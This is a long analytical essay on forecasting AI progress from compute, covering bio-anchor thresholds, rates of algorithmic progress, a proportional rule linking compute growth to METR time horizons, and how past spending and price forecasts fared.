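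GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from mid-2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If Cotra's medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is a fixed threshold, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹¹ from GPT-3's level to reach it.

| Threshold | Effective compute grows 2.5x a year | Effective compute grows 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 25.1 years (2045) | 9.7 years (2030) |
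| 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 27.6 years (2048) | 10.7 years (2031) |
| 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 30.2 years (2050) | 11.7 years (2032) |

A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 2.5 years at the lower growth rate and by one year at the higher rate. Switching from one growth rate to the other moves it by 17 years. For the threshold to be reached in 2031 at the lower rate of 2.5x a year, it would have to be more than five million times lower.

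This comparison depends on the distance to the threshold, because only an error in the growth rate compounds. If effective compute had to grow only tenfold, that would take 2.5 years at the lower rate and one year at the higher, so a tenfold error in the threshold would matter as much as any other error. Constant growth of 10.7x a year is also a strong assumption for long forecasts, because spending can't keep growing at its current pace.

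### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic progress makes up much of the difference between 2.5x and 10.7x. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They retrained six models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best model of 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. The 2019 model needed 44 times less FLOP than AlexNet. The FLOP required halved every 16 months, a 1.7x improvement per year.

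Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with halving times of two to three and a half years. Researchers could measure their progress on ImageNet directly and optimise for it, but they couldn't do that for a system that didn't exist yet. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Later studies found faster progress. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 results from language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. Their 95% confidence interval, from five to 14 months, corresponds to gains of 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Estimates published in 2025 range from about 3x to 60x a year.

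Estimates differ partly because they measure different tasks. Image recognition at the 2012 level is now easy, so most of the obvious ways to reduce the compute it needs have been found. A level that the best models have only just reached usually leaves a lot of room for improvement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that measured progress differs by about an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and gives this as the reason the ImageNet figure was too low for frontier AI.

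The rate also depends on scale. Suppose an old method's error falls with the 0.10th power of compute and a new method's with the 0.12th power, and the two are equally good at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The old method would need six times as much compute to match the new one at 10²² FLOP, and 40 times as much to match it at 10²⁶ FLOP. An experiment with small models would therefore greatly underestimate how much compute the new method saves in a large training run. The advantage of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, probably also grows with scale.

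The highest estimates may also reflect how cheap it is to match existing models, whereas a threshold forecast is about building a model better than any that exists. A developer trying to match last year's best model can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models (distillation), but this helps much less in surpassing the best model available.

*The Price of Progress* approaches the question through what customers pay. The price of running a model on a benchmark is roughly

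compute needed × cost of that compute × seller's markup,

so the yearly fall in price is the product of three separate improvements. The researchers collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted the logarithm of price to the date and the model's score, keeping only models that offered a new combination of low price and high score. They then used open models to isolate the markup. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computation.

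| Yearly fall in price for a given score | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Open models only | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Difference between the two, attributed to falling margins | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Open models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2x | 3.3x |

The estimate that algorithms improve about 3x a year is based on the last row. The 90% confidence intervals run from roughly 1.5x to 7x or 8x. To adjust for hardware, the researchers divided by 1.43 because they took Rahman's 30% as a fall in cost. If the 30% is instead a rise in performance per dollar, the divisor is 1.3 and algorithms improve about 3.5x a year.

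The estimate depends more on which models are included. Including all open models, instead of only the best value at each date, lowers algorithmic progress to 1.9x for mathematics and eliminates it for science questions. Prices also fell much faster for better models. For open and closed models together, the price of a top-range score on science questions fell 31x a year, compared with 1.7x for a bottom-range score. The study measures the cost of running models, so it can't show directly how much cheaper training has become. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which raises the training compute.

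The worked example has a 10¹¹-fold gap in effective compute, and compute grows 3.6x a year. Closing the gap takes 16 years if algorithmic progress is 1.3x a year, 11 years if it is 3x and eight if it is 6x. At 60x, effective compute would have crossed the gap in under five years, by early 2025. A forecaster who believes the 60x figure therefore has to use a much higher threshold or accept that frontier training doesn't improve at that rate. About 3x is a reasonable central rate, with 6x as a serious alternative.

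### Does the brain's compute matter?

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that no adjustment to the numbers could fix Cotra's approach, because the compute AI needs depends on how much its designers know, and nobody can plot either that knowledge or the compute required at each level of it. He described the brain as one example of a mind, which evolution built by very different means. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, and he saw no better reason to compare the brain's computation with a computer's.

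He also used past progress to test the assumption that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years. By his reckoning, the assumption implied that 2006 methods could match any AI achievement of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute. But researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. He expected estimates based on today's methods to be too high because knowledge mostly accumulates, so their middle value shouldn't serve as a median.

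Holden Karnofsky then helped run Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the report. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he answered that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make. Cotra didn't claim that developers would build transformative AI by training one enormous model, or that her whole forecast was the year they could afford to do so. In another essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date.

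The comparison with watts is less damaging to the three neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, because they take only one number from the brain and the rest from measurements of artificial networks. The Direct Approach uses no numbers from the brain and still gives a requirement of 10³¹ to 10³⁴ FLOP, within the range of Cotra's short and medium horizons. But the agreement could easily be luck, since the uncertainties are so large.

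Yudkowsky's point about accumulating knowledge is stronger. Both methods estimate the compute needed to reach transformative AI by brute force, and developers will take a route that needs less if they find one. That is a good reason to treat the resulting dates as late estimates, as Karnofsky's defence also implies, but it doesn't give an earlier date, because nobody knows how much less compute the other routes need. Yudkowsky's test against 2006 also exposes a weakness in the rate used for algorithmic progress, since a method that can't scale needs far more than 50 times the compute to match one that can.

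### Assumed hardware progress and fixed inputs

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law continues. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any threshold becomes affordable, even re-running evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, and that the model is useful because it calculates a date from that assumption.

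The simplified version of Cotra's model can show how much the forecast date depends on hardware. In each row, one kind of progress stops and the other two continue as she assumed.

| Change | Chance of enough compute by 2050 |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| FLOP per dollar stays at its 2020 level | 19% |
| Algorithms stay at their 2020 level | 25% |
| Spending stays at $1 billion per training run | 26% |

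Hardware matters most, as Nostalgebraist suspected, but the conclusion also depends heavily on spending and algorithms. Hardware matters less if algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed. At 3x a year for 30 years, they would cut the compute requirement by 14 orders of magnitude, and stalled hardware would hardly matter. But such rapid progress probably couldn't continue without more compute for experiments, so it isn't really separate from the assumption that hardware stalls.

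Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but used single values for how fast compute gets cheaper and how fast algorithms improve. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that this made the forecast overconfident.

The effect is largest for early dates. In the simplified model, the chance of enough compute by 2030 is 8% with Cotra's rates for algorithms and 28% if algorithms improve 3x a year without a limit. A forecaster who considered the two equally likely should have put the chance at 18%, more than twice the 8% from Cotra's rates. Cotra published a spreadsheet in which readers could change the rates, and she also gave earlier and later medians, but neither adds the probability of those alternatives to her main forecast.

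Epoch AI's model fixes this by drawing every rate from a range, which is one reason its results extend from 2025 to 2084. It still keeps most of the growth rates constant within each run until they near a limit, and it draws them independently of one another. If a slump in investment would also slow hardware and algorithms, as seems likely, the model produces too few runs in which all three slow down together.

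## From slower compute growth to slower capability growth

A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI will improve, not when it will reach some level, doesn't need a threshold. It is enough to measure how a capability score grew while compute was growing, and then apply the same ratio to a forecast of compute:

future capability growth = future compute growth × (past capability growth ÷ past compute growth).

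For METR's time horizon and for compute, "growth" means the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so half the growth of 4x a year is 2x a year. The ECI rises in a straight line, so its growth is the number of points it gains each year. If it gains 14 points a year when compute grows 4x a year, it should gain 7 points a year when compute grows 2x.

The ratio is only useful if growth in compute causes growth in capability. Whitfill and colleagues derive a rule relating the two from a short model of how AI research works.

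### Deriving the proportional rule

The time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute: Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

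As in GATE's research equation, λ measures how much extra input helps, and a positive β makes each improvement harder to find than the last. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E^λ rises faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up until A^β is rising just as fast. From then on,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research and development (R&D) compute, then C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting this into the first equation gives

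growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model means γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, and a separate rough estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is 0.95. The multiplier is therefore 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.885. If compute grows 4x a year, the horizon grows 4^0.885 = 3.4x a year, doubling every 6.8 months, which is close to the seven months METR measured. If compute grows only 2x a year, the horizon doubles every 14 months. The same framework implies that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year, in line with the central estimates given earlier.

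### The assumption about research labour

The derivation assumes that the horizon depends only on effective compute, that the split of compute between training and experiments stays fixed, and that algorithmic progress adjusts quickly when compute growth changes. Its most debatable assumption is that compute is the only limit on algorithmic research. If so, adding human or AI researchers would not speed up that research, and AI could not accelerate its own improvement on a fixed stock of chips.

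In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let labour matter:

growth of A = (λ/β) × (0.33 × growth of E + 0.67 × growth of labour).

OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6x a year. If labour grows at that rate, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the paper concludes that labour makes little difference.

That conclusion depends on labour growing slowly. If compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year while labour grows 1.6x a year, the formula gives a 43% fall in horizon growth. But if AI assistants raised the growth of effective labour to 4x a year at the same time, horizon growth would fall by only 15%.

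*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, uses a model with this kind of feedback. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, but more capable AI also speeds it up. The model's capability index runs from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom. The first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Compute still affects the pace in this model, but a forecast that assumed a constant ratio between compute growth and capability growth would miss most of the acceleration.

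### A test on two model families

The derivation predicts that, among models built with the same algorithms, the horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes forms a straight line, with the same slope for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, families whose members differ mainly in size. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also estimated horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

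The fit used 30 data points. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (shared-slope R² = 0.906). The trend levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same error raised R² to 0.949.

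Some flattening remained. A curve whose slope falls as compute grows fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under this curve, OpenAI's projected slowdown delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

This is reasonable evidence for the link between training compute and the horizon over about four orders of magnitude, though it comes from only two families. It can't test the link between experiments and algorithms, because algorithms don't change within a family. That link is the more doubtful half of the derivation, and it rests on theory.

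### Redoing the forecast with larger budgets

The forecast mentioned at the start, in which one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, used OpenAI's spending projections as of September 2025. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Models reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length later than they reach 50%, so more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and for those the delay would be even longer.

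A slowdown that starts around 2028 can delay a 2029 milestone by four years only if compute growth falls to roughly a quarter of its old rate, or about 1.4x a year. Cheaper hardware provides that much growth when spending is flat. OpenAI's 2026 projections are far higher, so the forecast needs redoing.

The next table does this in outline. It starts from a horizon of six hours at the end of 2025, which is about what METR estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI's compute spending rises from $16 billion in 2025 to $50 billion in 2026 and then follows the company's projections, while price-performance grows 1.4x a year. R&D's share of compute stays fixed. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues collected, compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the table sets the ratio of their growth rates to 1.

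| OpenAI's compute spending | One-month tasks (170 hours) | One-year tasks (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown: horizon doubles every seven months | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |
| $856 billion for 2026–2030, constant growth | Early 2029 | Early 2032 |
| $856 billion, with most of the growth before 2029 | Late 2028 | Early 2034 |
| $600 billion for 2026–2030, constant growth | Mid-2029 | Early 2033 |
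| As in the second row, but flat after 2028 | Mid-2029 | Late 2036 |

The third row assumes yearly spending of $50, $105, $190, $245 and $266 billion, and every row extends its last growth rate beyond 2030. The horizon now reaches one month at almost the same time on every path, because tripling spending in 2026 raises it much of the way there. The delay is now in reaching one-year tasks, which happens two years later if the same $856 billion is spent earlier in the period, because spending grows more slowly by the end.

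The table is sensitive to its inputs. Changing the multiplier from 1 to 0.885 moves the second row's date for one-month tasks to late 2029. The starting horizon is even less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. At the second row's growth rate, the horizon takes three years to grow from 5 to 66 hours.

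The rule's estimates may already have been too low for 2026. It gives a horizon of about nine hours for April, whereas Globaia puts METR's longest measured horizon that month at roughly 17 hours. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, and the comparison sets an estimate based on one company's spending against a measurement of another company's model.

### Did compute speed up in 2024?

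Capability growth sped up in 2024, which gives a better test of whether it is proportional to compute growth. Epoch AI finds that the ECI rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, though the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3.1x. It also finds that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. If the two were proportional, compute growth should have sped up by a similar amount.

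Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and METR's horizons for the same models don't show this.

| Models compared | Growth of training compute | Growth of time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023) | 4.5x a year | 3.6x a year |
| GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025) | 1.6x a year | 3.9x a year |
| GPT-4 (2023) to Grok 4 (2025) | 3.9x a year | 3.7x a year |

The best horizon grew unevenly between the end points. It rose only from 5 to 9 minutes in the year after GPT-4, then jumped to 19 minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and to 137 minutes with GPT-5. Grok 4 used almost eight times as much training compute as GPT-5 but had a shorter horizon.

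Whitfill and colleagues could reply that their rule concerns all R&D compute, most of which goes on experiments. But OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew only about 1.8x from 2024 to 2025, or 2.5x in computation at 1.4x price-performance. Even if compute for experiments had grown 4x a year since GPT-4, the formula with separate terms for training and experiments would give horizon growth of

e^(0.454 × (ln 1.6 + 0.95 × ln 4)) ≈ 2.3x a year,

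well below the measured 3.9x. Closing the gap would require algorithms to improve about 12x a year. GPT-5's training compute is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction, but even the high end gives only 2.8x. So something other than faster growth in compute probably raised the horizon.

The most likely explanation is reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning in which developers have a model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The resulting models write out long intermediate steps, so they use more compute for each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that, on three of four measures, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted new results best, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure,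 which allows models only five attempts at submitting code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This fits the explanation, although the measure covers only about a year of models from before reasoning training.

The timing fits less well. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, puts the break in METR's data in early 2024, months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and several non-reasoning models already lie on the faster trend. But the date is uncertain. Repeated estimates that each left out a fifth of the data ranged from the start of 2023 to May 2024. One reader suggested that developers had begun using reinforcement learning on code before any model produced long chains of reasoning, which would explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, lies on the faster trend.

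### A one-time gain or a new rate?

If reasoning training caused a single jump, a forecaster should use the old ratio from a higher starting point. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the speed-up came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale, and that once it had caught up, the trend would be less than a year ahead of the old line.

The arithmetic supports this view. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to total compute. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* makes the same point and thinks the 80% horizon returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model of April 2025.

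The ECI hasn't slowed in this way. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose 14.8 points a year between the first reasoning models and GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year from then until June 2026. Either reinforcement learning had more room to grow than this argument implies, or another source of progress replaced its gains as they ran out.

At Anthropic, AI itself may have sped up capability growth. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). METR was "confident" that faster scaling of training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic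 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That implies that without AI's help, scores would have risen only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

A rule based on compute alone would have predicted no acceleration from this cause. METR's finding is the strongest evidence so far against leaving out labour, but it has several weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The finding also depends heavily on models the public can't test. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could show a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. The statement about compute, as quoted, concerns training, so faster growth in compute for experiments could still have contributed.

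AI may also progress more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of research tasks AI completes at 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to apply the ratio for benchmark tasks to research projects.

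### The case for a straight line

Some forecasters would ignore compute and extrapolate the horizon's trend over time. They accept that the trend would break if investment collapsed or AI greatly accelerated research, but they expect smaller changes to have little effect on it.

Their main example is Moore's law. In a rough plot, chip progress up to 2010 fits a straight line better against time than against the industry's revenue or investment. Cumulative investment fits notably better than yearly investment, but still slightly worse than time. Someone who adjusted a forecast in 1990 for expected investment would probably have made it worse. They would also have struggled to foresee inventions like extreme ultraviolet lithography, which took decades to reach factories after researchers demonstrated its basic optics in 1986. On this view, many things speed up or slow down a technology, and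 they mostly cancel out unless one of them is very large.

The obvious reply is that if a collapse in investment would end the trend, a moderate slowdown in investment should slow it. The chip data can't settle this because, as with Moore's law and Wright's law earlier, time and cumulative investment give almost the same forecast when inputs grow exponentially. The same problem affects Whitfill and colleagues. Compute and the horizon both rose exponentially between 2019 and 2025, so the two trends alone can't show that one caused the other.

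The chip example is a good argument against small adjustments. It is a weaker argument against adjusting for a fall in compute growth from 4x to 1.4x a year, which has no precedent in the AI data. The table shows that the choice of forecast matters little for one-month tasks and a great deal for one-year tasks. A straight line is the safer forecast for the next two years, but anyone extending it beyond 2030 needs to explain why progress would continue with much slower compute growth.

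### How long the effect takes

New compute doesn't improve models immediately. In Nesov's schedule, the hardware is running by the end of the year before a model appears. Experiments take longer to improve models, because researchers have to find a better method, check that it works at scale and use it in the next generation of models. A lag of two or three years is therefore plausible. With that lag, a slowdown in compute growth in 2028 would not slow capability growth until 2030 or 2031.

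Whitfill and colleagues leave out such delays for simplicity. They also use the rate at which algorithmic progress eventually settles. If compute for experiments had been growing 4x a year and suddenly stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow gradually rather than stop at once. With β set at 1 (an invented value), its rate would take about nine months to halve.

A lag between compute growth and capability growth could also explain some of the recent acceleration. The computing power of AI chips sold grew roughly 6x in 2023, then about 2.5x a year. If capability follows two or three years behind, the 2023 surge would produce faster progress in 2025 and 2026, and progress should slow by about 2027. This explanation is consistent with METR's finding on training compute only if the added compute improved capability through experiments. But a forecaster who allows any lag can match almost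 any past change in pace, so it is better to choose the length of the lag before looking at the data.

### Owning compute and using it

The proportional rule takes the share of compute that goes to R&D as given, but a company can change that share within days. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 over safety concerns. If the horizon otherwise grows 3.3x a year, two weeks without any progress would leave it about 4.5% shorter at every later date. A longer pause would delay progress by less than its length if the company keeps buying chips. After six months, a developer whose compute grows 4x a year would restart with twice as much compute and could make up some of the lost progress.

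*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies make a lasting shift of compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Companies would first log every job on their chips, classify each by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In the paper's example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and customers 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research rapidly accelerates itself, by about a year.

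The proportional rule gives a similar figure. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If total compute still grows 4x a year, research compute regains its old level after ln 4.3 / ln 4 = 1.05 years. The delay stays at about a year however long the cap lasts. To slow growth permanently, the share would have to keep falling. If it halved every year, research compute would grow 2x a year instead of 4x.

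In *Agreements Have a Clock*, by contrast, the pace of research depends on the square root of research compute, so the same cut roughly halves the pace at any given level of capability, and the delay keeps growing while the cap lasts. The results differ because the proportional rule, unlike this model, assumes that ideas get harder to find. Under that assumption, progress depends on how fast compute grows, so a one-time cut matters only until growth makes up for it.

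Forecasters can't yet apply either calculation to a real company, because the split between capabilities and other research isn't public. Globaia reports that METR planned to check the split at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions. Until audited figures exist, forecasters who rely on chip purchases should state what share they assume will go to research and show how the forecast date changes if that share falls.

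## How past forecasts of spending, prices and capability turned out

Forecasters have predicted the amount of compute developers would use more accurately than the capabilities it would produce. Cotra's 2020 assumptions imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run of that year, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Yet the blogger Scott Alexander concludes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that her median date for transformative AI, around 2050, no longer seems plausible.

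Most of the outcomes used to score these forecasts are themselves estimates, usually by Epoch AI, because developers rarely publish what their models cost.

### Early hardware forecasts and OpenAI's trend

In the oldest forecasts, Moravec and Kurzweil predicted how much computing $1,000 would buy. Moravec expected 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s, and Kurzweil expected 2 × 10¹⁶ around 2023. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000 and did 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so $1,000 bought 3.3 × 10¹³. If a 16-bit operation counts as an instruction, Kurzweil's forecast was 600 times too high. At growth of 1.4x a year in operations per second per dollar, $1,000 will buy Moravec's figure around 2026 and Kurzweil's around 2042.

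OpenAI's 2018 post gave no dated forecast, but the trend it described soon broke. The post reported a 300,000-fold rise in training compute since AlexNet, which puts the largest training run at the end of 2017 at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would have reached 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2020 and 10³¹ by mid-2025. GPT-3's training compute was about 1/200 of the first figure, and Grok 4's was less than 1/20,000 of the second.

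Carey warned in 2018 that growth in the compute used for the largest training runs would hit a spending limit of 1% of US GDP between about 2022 and 2028. His range was reasonable, assuming the trend continued. Compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5x a year, which means costs would grow 8.2x a year if hardware improved 1.4x a year. At Cotra's 2020 price of a dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP, the largest run of 2017 would have cost $1.4 million, and at 8.2x a year the cost would have reached 1% of GDP in 2023.

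He was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended long before spending approached the limit. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, and even Grok 4, at $500 million, cost less than a six-hundredth of 1% of GDP. The trend had already been over for years when Lohn and Musser repeated the warning about cost in 2022. Its end didn't mean that spending was near its peak, since the cost of the largest training run rose a hundredfold between 2020 and 2025.

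### Cotra's spending and price assumptions

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $20 million at the end of 2020, $80 million at the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025. Known models cost less throughout, at about $5 million for GPT-3, $40 million for GPT-4 in 2022 and $500 million for Grok 4 in 2025. Her growth rate was much closer, at about 2.2x to 2.7x a year, depending on when in 2025 the billion-dollar run takes place, compared with an actual rate of about 2.5x. She also meant her figures to include unreleased models, which she thought might be two to eight times as large as the published ones, so some of the gap may come from runs that companies haven't disclosed.

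She also underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy. She expected 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, but training Grok 4 yielded about 10¹⁸, or 2.5 times as much. An H100 rented at $2.12 an hour and running at 40% of its peak speed gives 7 × 10¹⁷. Her forecast of total compute was accurate partly because this error offset her cost estimate, which was twice the actual figure.

In 2022, she raised the price-performance figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists her reasons. Her reference chip already had a successor two to three times as powerful, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Taking the middle of each range, these corrections multiply to 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 9.4, which accounts for the whole increase.

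Each correction was sensible, but together they moved the figure further from what Grok 4's training achieved. With a $1 billion budget, the new figure would have implied that the largest training run of 2025 used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the actual amount. However, Cotra lowered her expectations for the budget at the same time.

### What the superforecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a second set of forecasts of the same inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). About 30 of the superforecasters answered each question about compute.

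| Input | Cotra, 2020 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $390 million (GPT-4.5, early 2025), $500 million (Grok 4, mid-2025) |
| Later growth in that cost | 1.4x a year until about 2040 | 1.09x a year to 2050 | 2.4x to 3.5x a year up to 2025 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 0.7–1 × 10¹⁸ in real training runs |
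| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3x a year | 1.18x a year | 1.3x to 1.5x a year |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2x to 1.4x a year | 1.5x a year (image recognition only) | About 3x a year |

The superforecasters' worst error was on spending. Their 90% range for training cost at the end of 2024 was $10 million to $70 million. Two months after that date, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which cost several times the top of that range. Their median was slightly below the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before the tournament ended. They expected the cost to double every 8.4 years, which implies about $300 million in 2050, a level Grok 4 passed 25 years early. Even their most aggressive figures imply only about $1 billion in 2050. If costs grow 2.4x a year from Grok 4's level, they will reach that in 2026.

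According to Hadshar, many forecasters estimated the current cost and then applied a modest multiplier. Some teams argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million, that companies were cutting back, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. The experts began with higher numbers and lowered them after discussion, which made their forecasts less accurate. The low forecasts were partly excusable, since *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that it was unclear in October 2022 how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4. But Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, much of it as computing services, so a budget far above $35 million was conceivable.

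Whether the forecasters were also wrong about price depends on how it is measured. Hadshar considered their forecast already wrong in 2023, because Epoch AI's estimate for the best-value GPU was about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times their median for 2024. The forecast was quite close to the FLOP per dollar that developers got in real training runs. The tournament question was about the retail price of a processor, which matches neither measure exactly. Some participants also relied on old data and unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did.

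Using the superforecasters' medians in Cotra's model lowers the probability of enough compute by 2050 from 46% to 20% and moves the median date from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending is the largest cause. The superforecasters themselves gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the model with their inputs gives 35%, so most of their doubt came from something other than compute prices or budgets.

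Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also guessed too low. Their median forecast for the compute used in the largest training run up to a given date was 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The actual figure was 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, about the scale of GPT-4 and 19 times the median. The seriousness of the error depends on how far ahead they were forecasting, so this result mainly adds to the evidence that forecasts were too low.

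### The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*

The April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* made more detailed predictions, and its authors graded those for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that compute grew mostly at the pace they had forecast. The size of the largest training run may be an exception, since their best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5.

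Dean's example of a training run, described earlier, helps to locate the error.

| Step | Dean's forecast for July 2025 to February 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the world | 18 million H100-equivalents | More than 15 million at the start of 2026 |
| Leading developer's share | 9% | About 8–10% each for OpenAI and Anthropic, if they have equal shares |
| Largest training run | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |

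The first two forecasts were accurate. The third was eight times too high, unless someone trained a much larger model in secret. Dean had expected the developer to put 40% of its compute into a single run, but GPT-4.5 accounted for only about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending. Developers bought roughly as many chips as expected but used more of them than expected for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

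The authors also calculated a pace for each prediction. A pace of 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means they moved half as fast. The average pace was about 65% across categories of prediction. Across the 15 individual predictions it was 75%, partly because seven of them concerned compute. The authors prefer the lower figure because they care more about capability, and because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can do.

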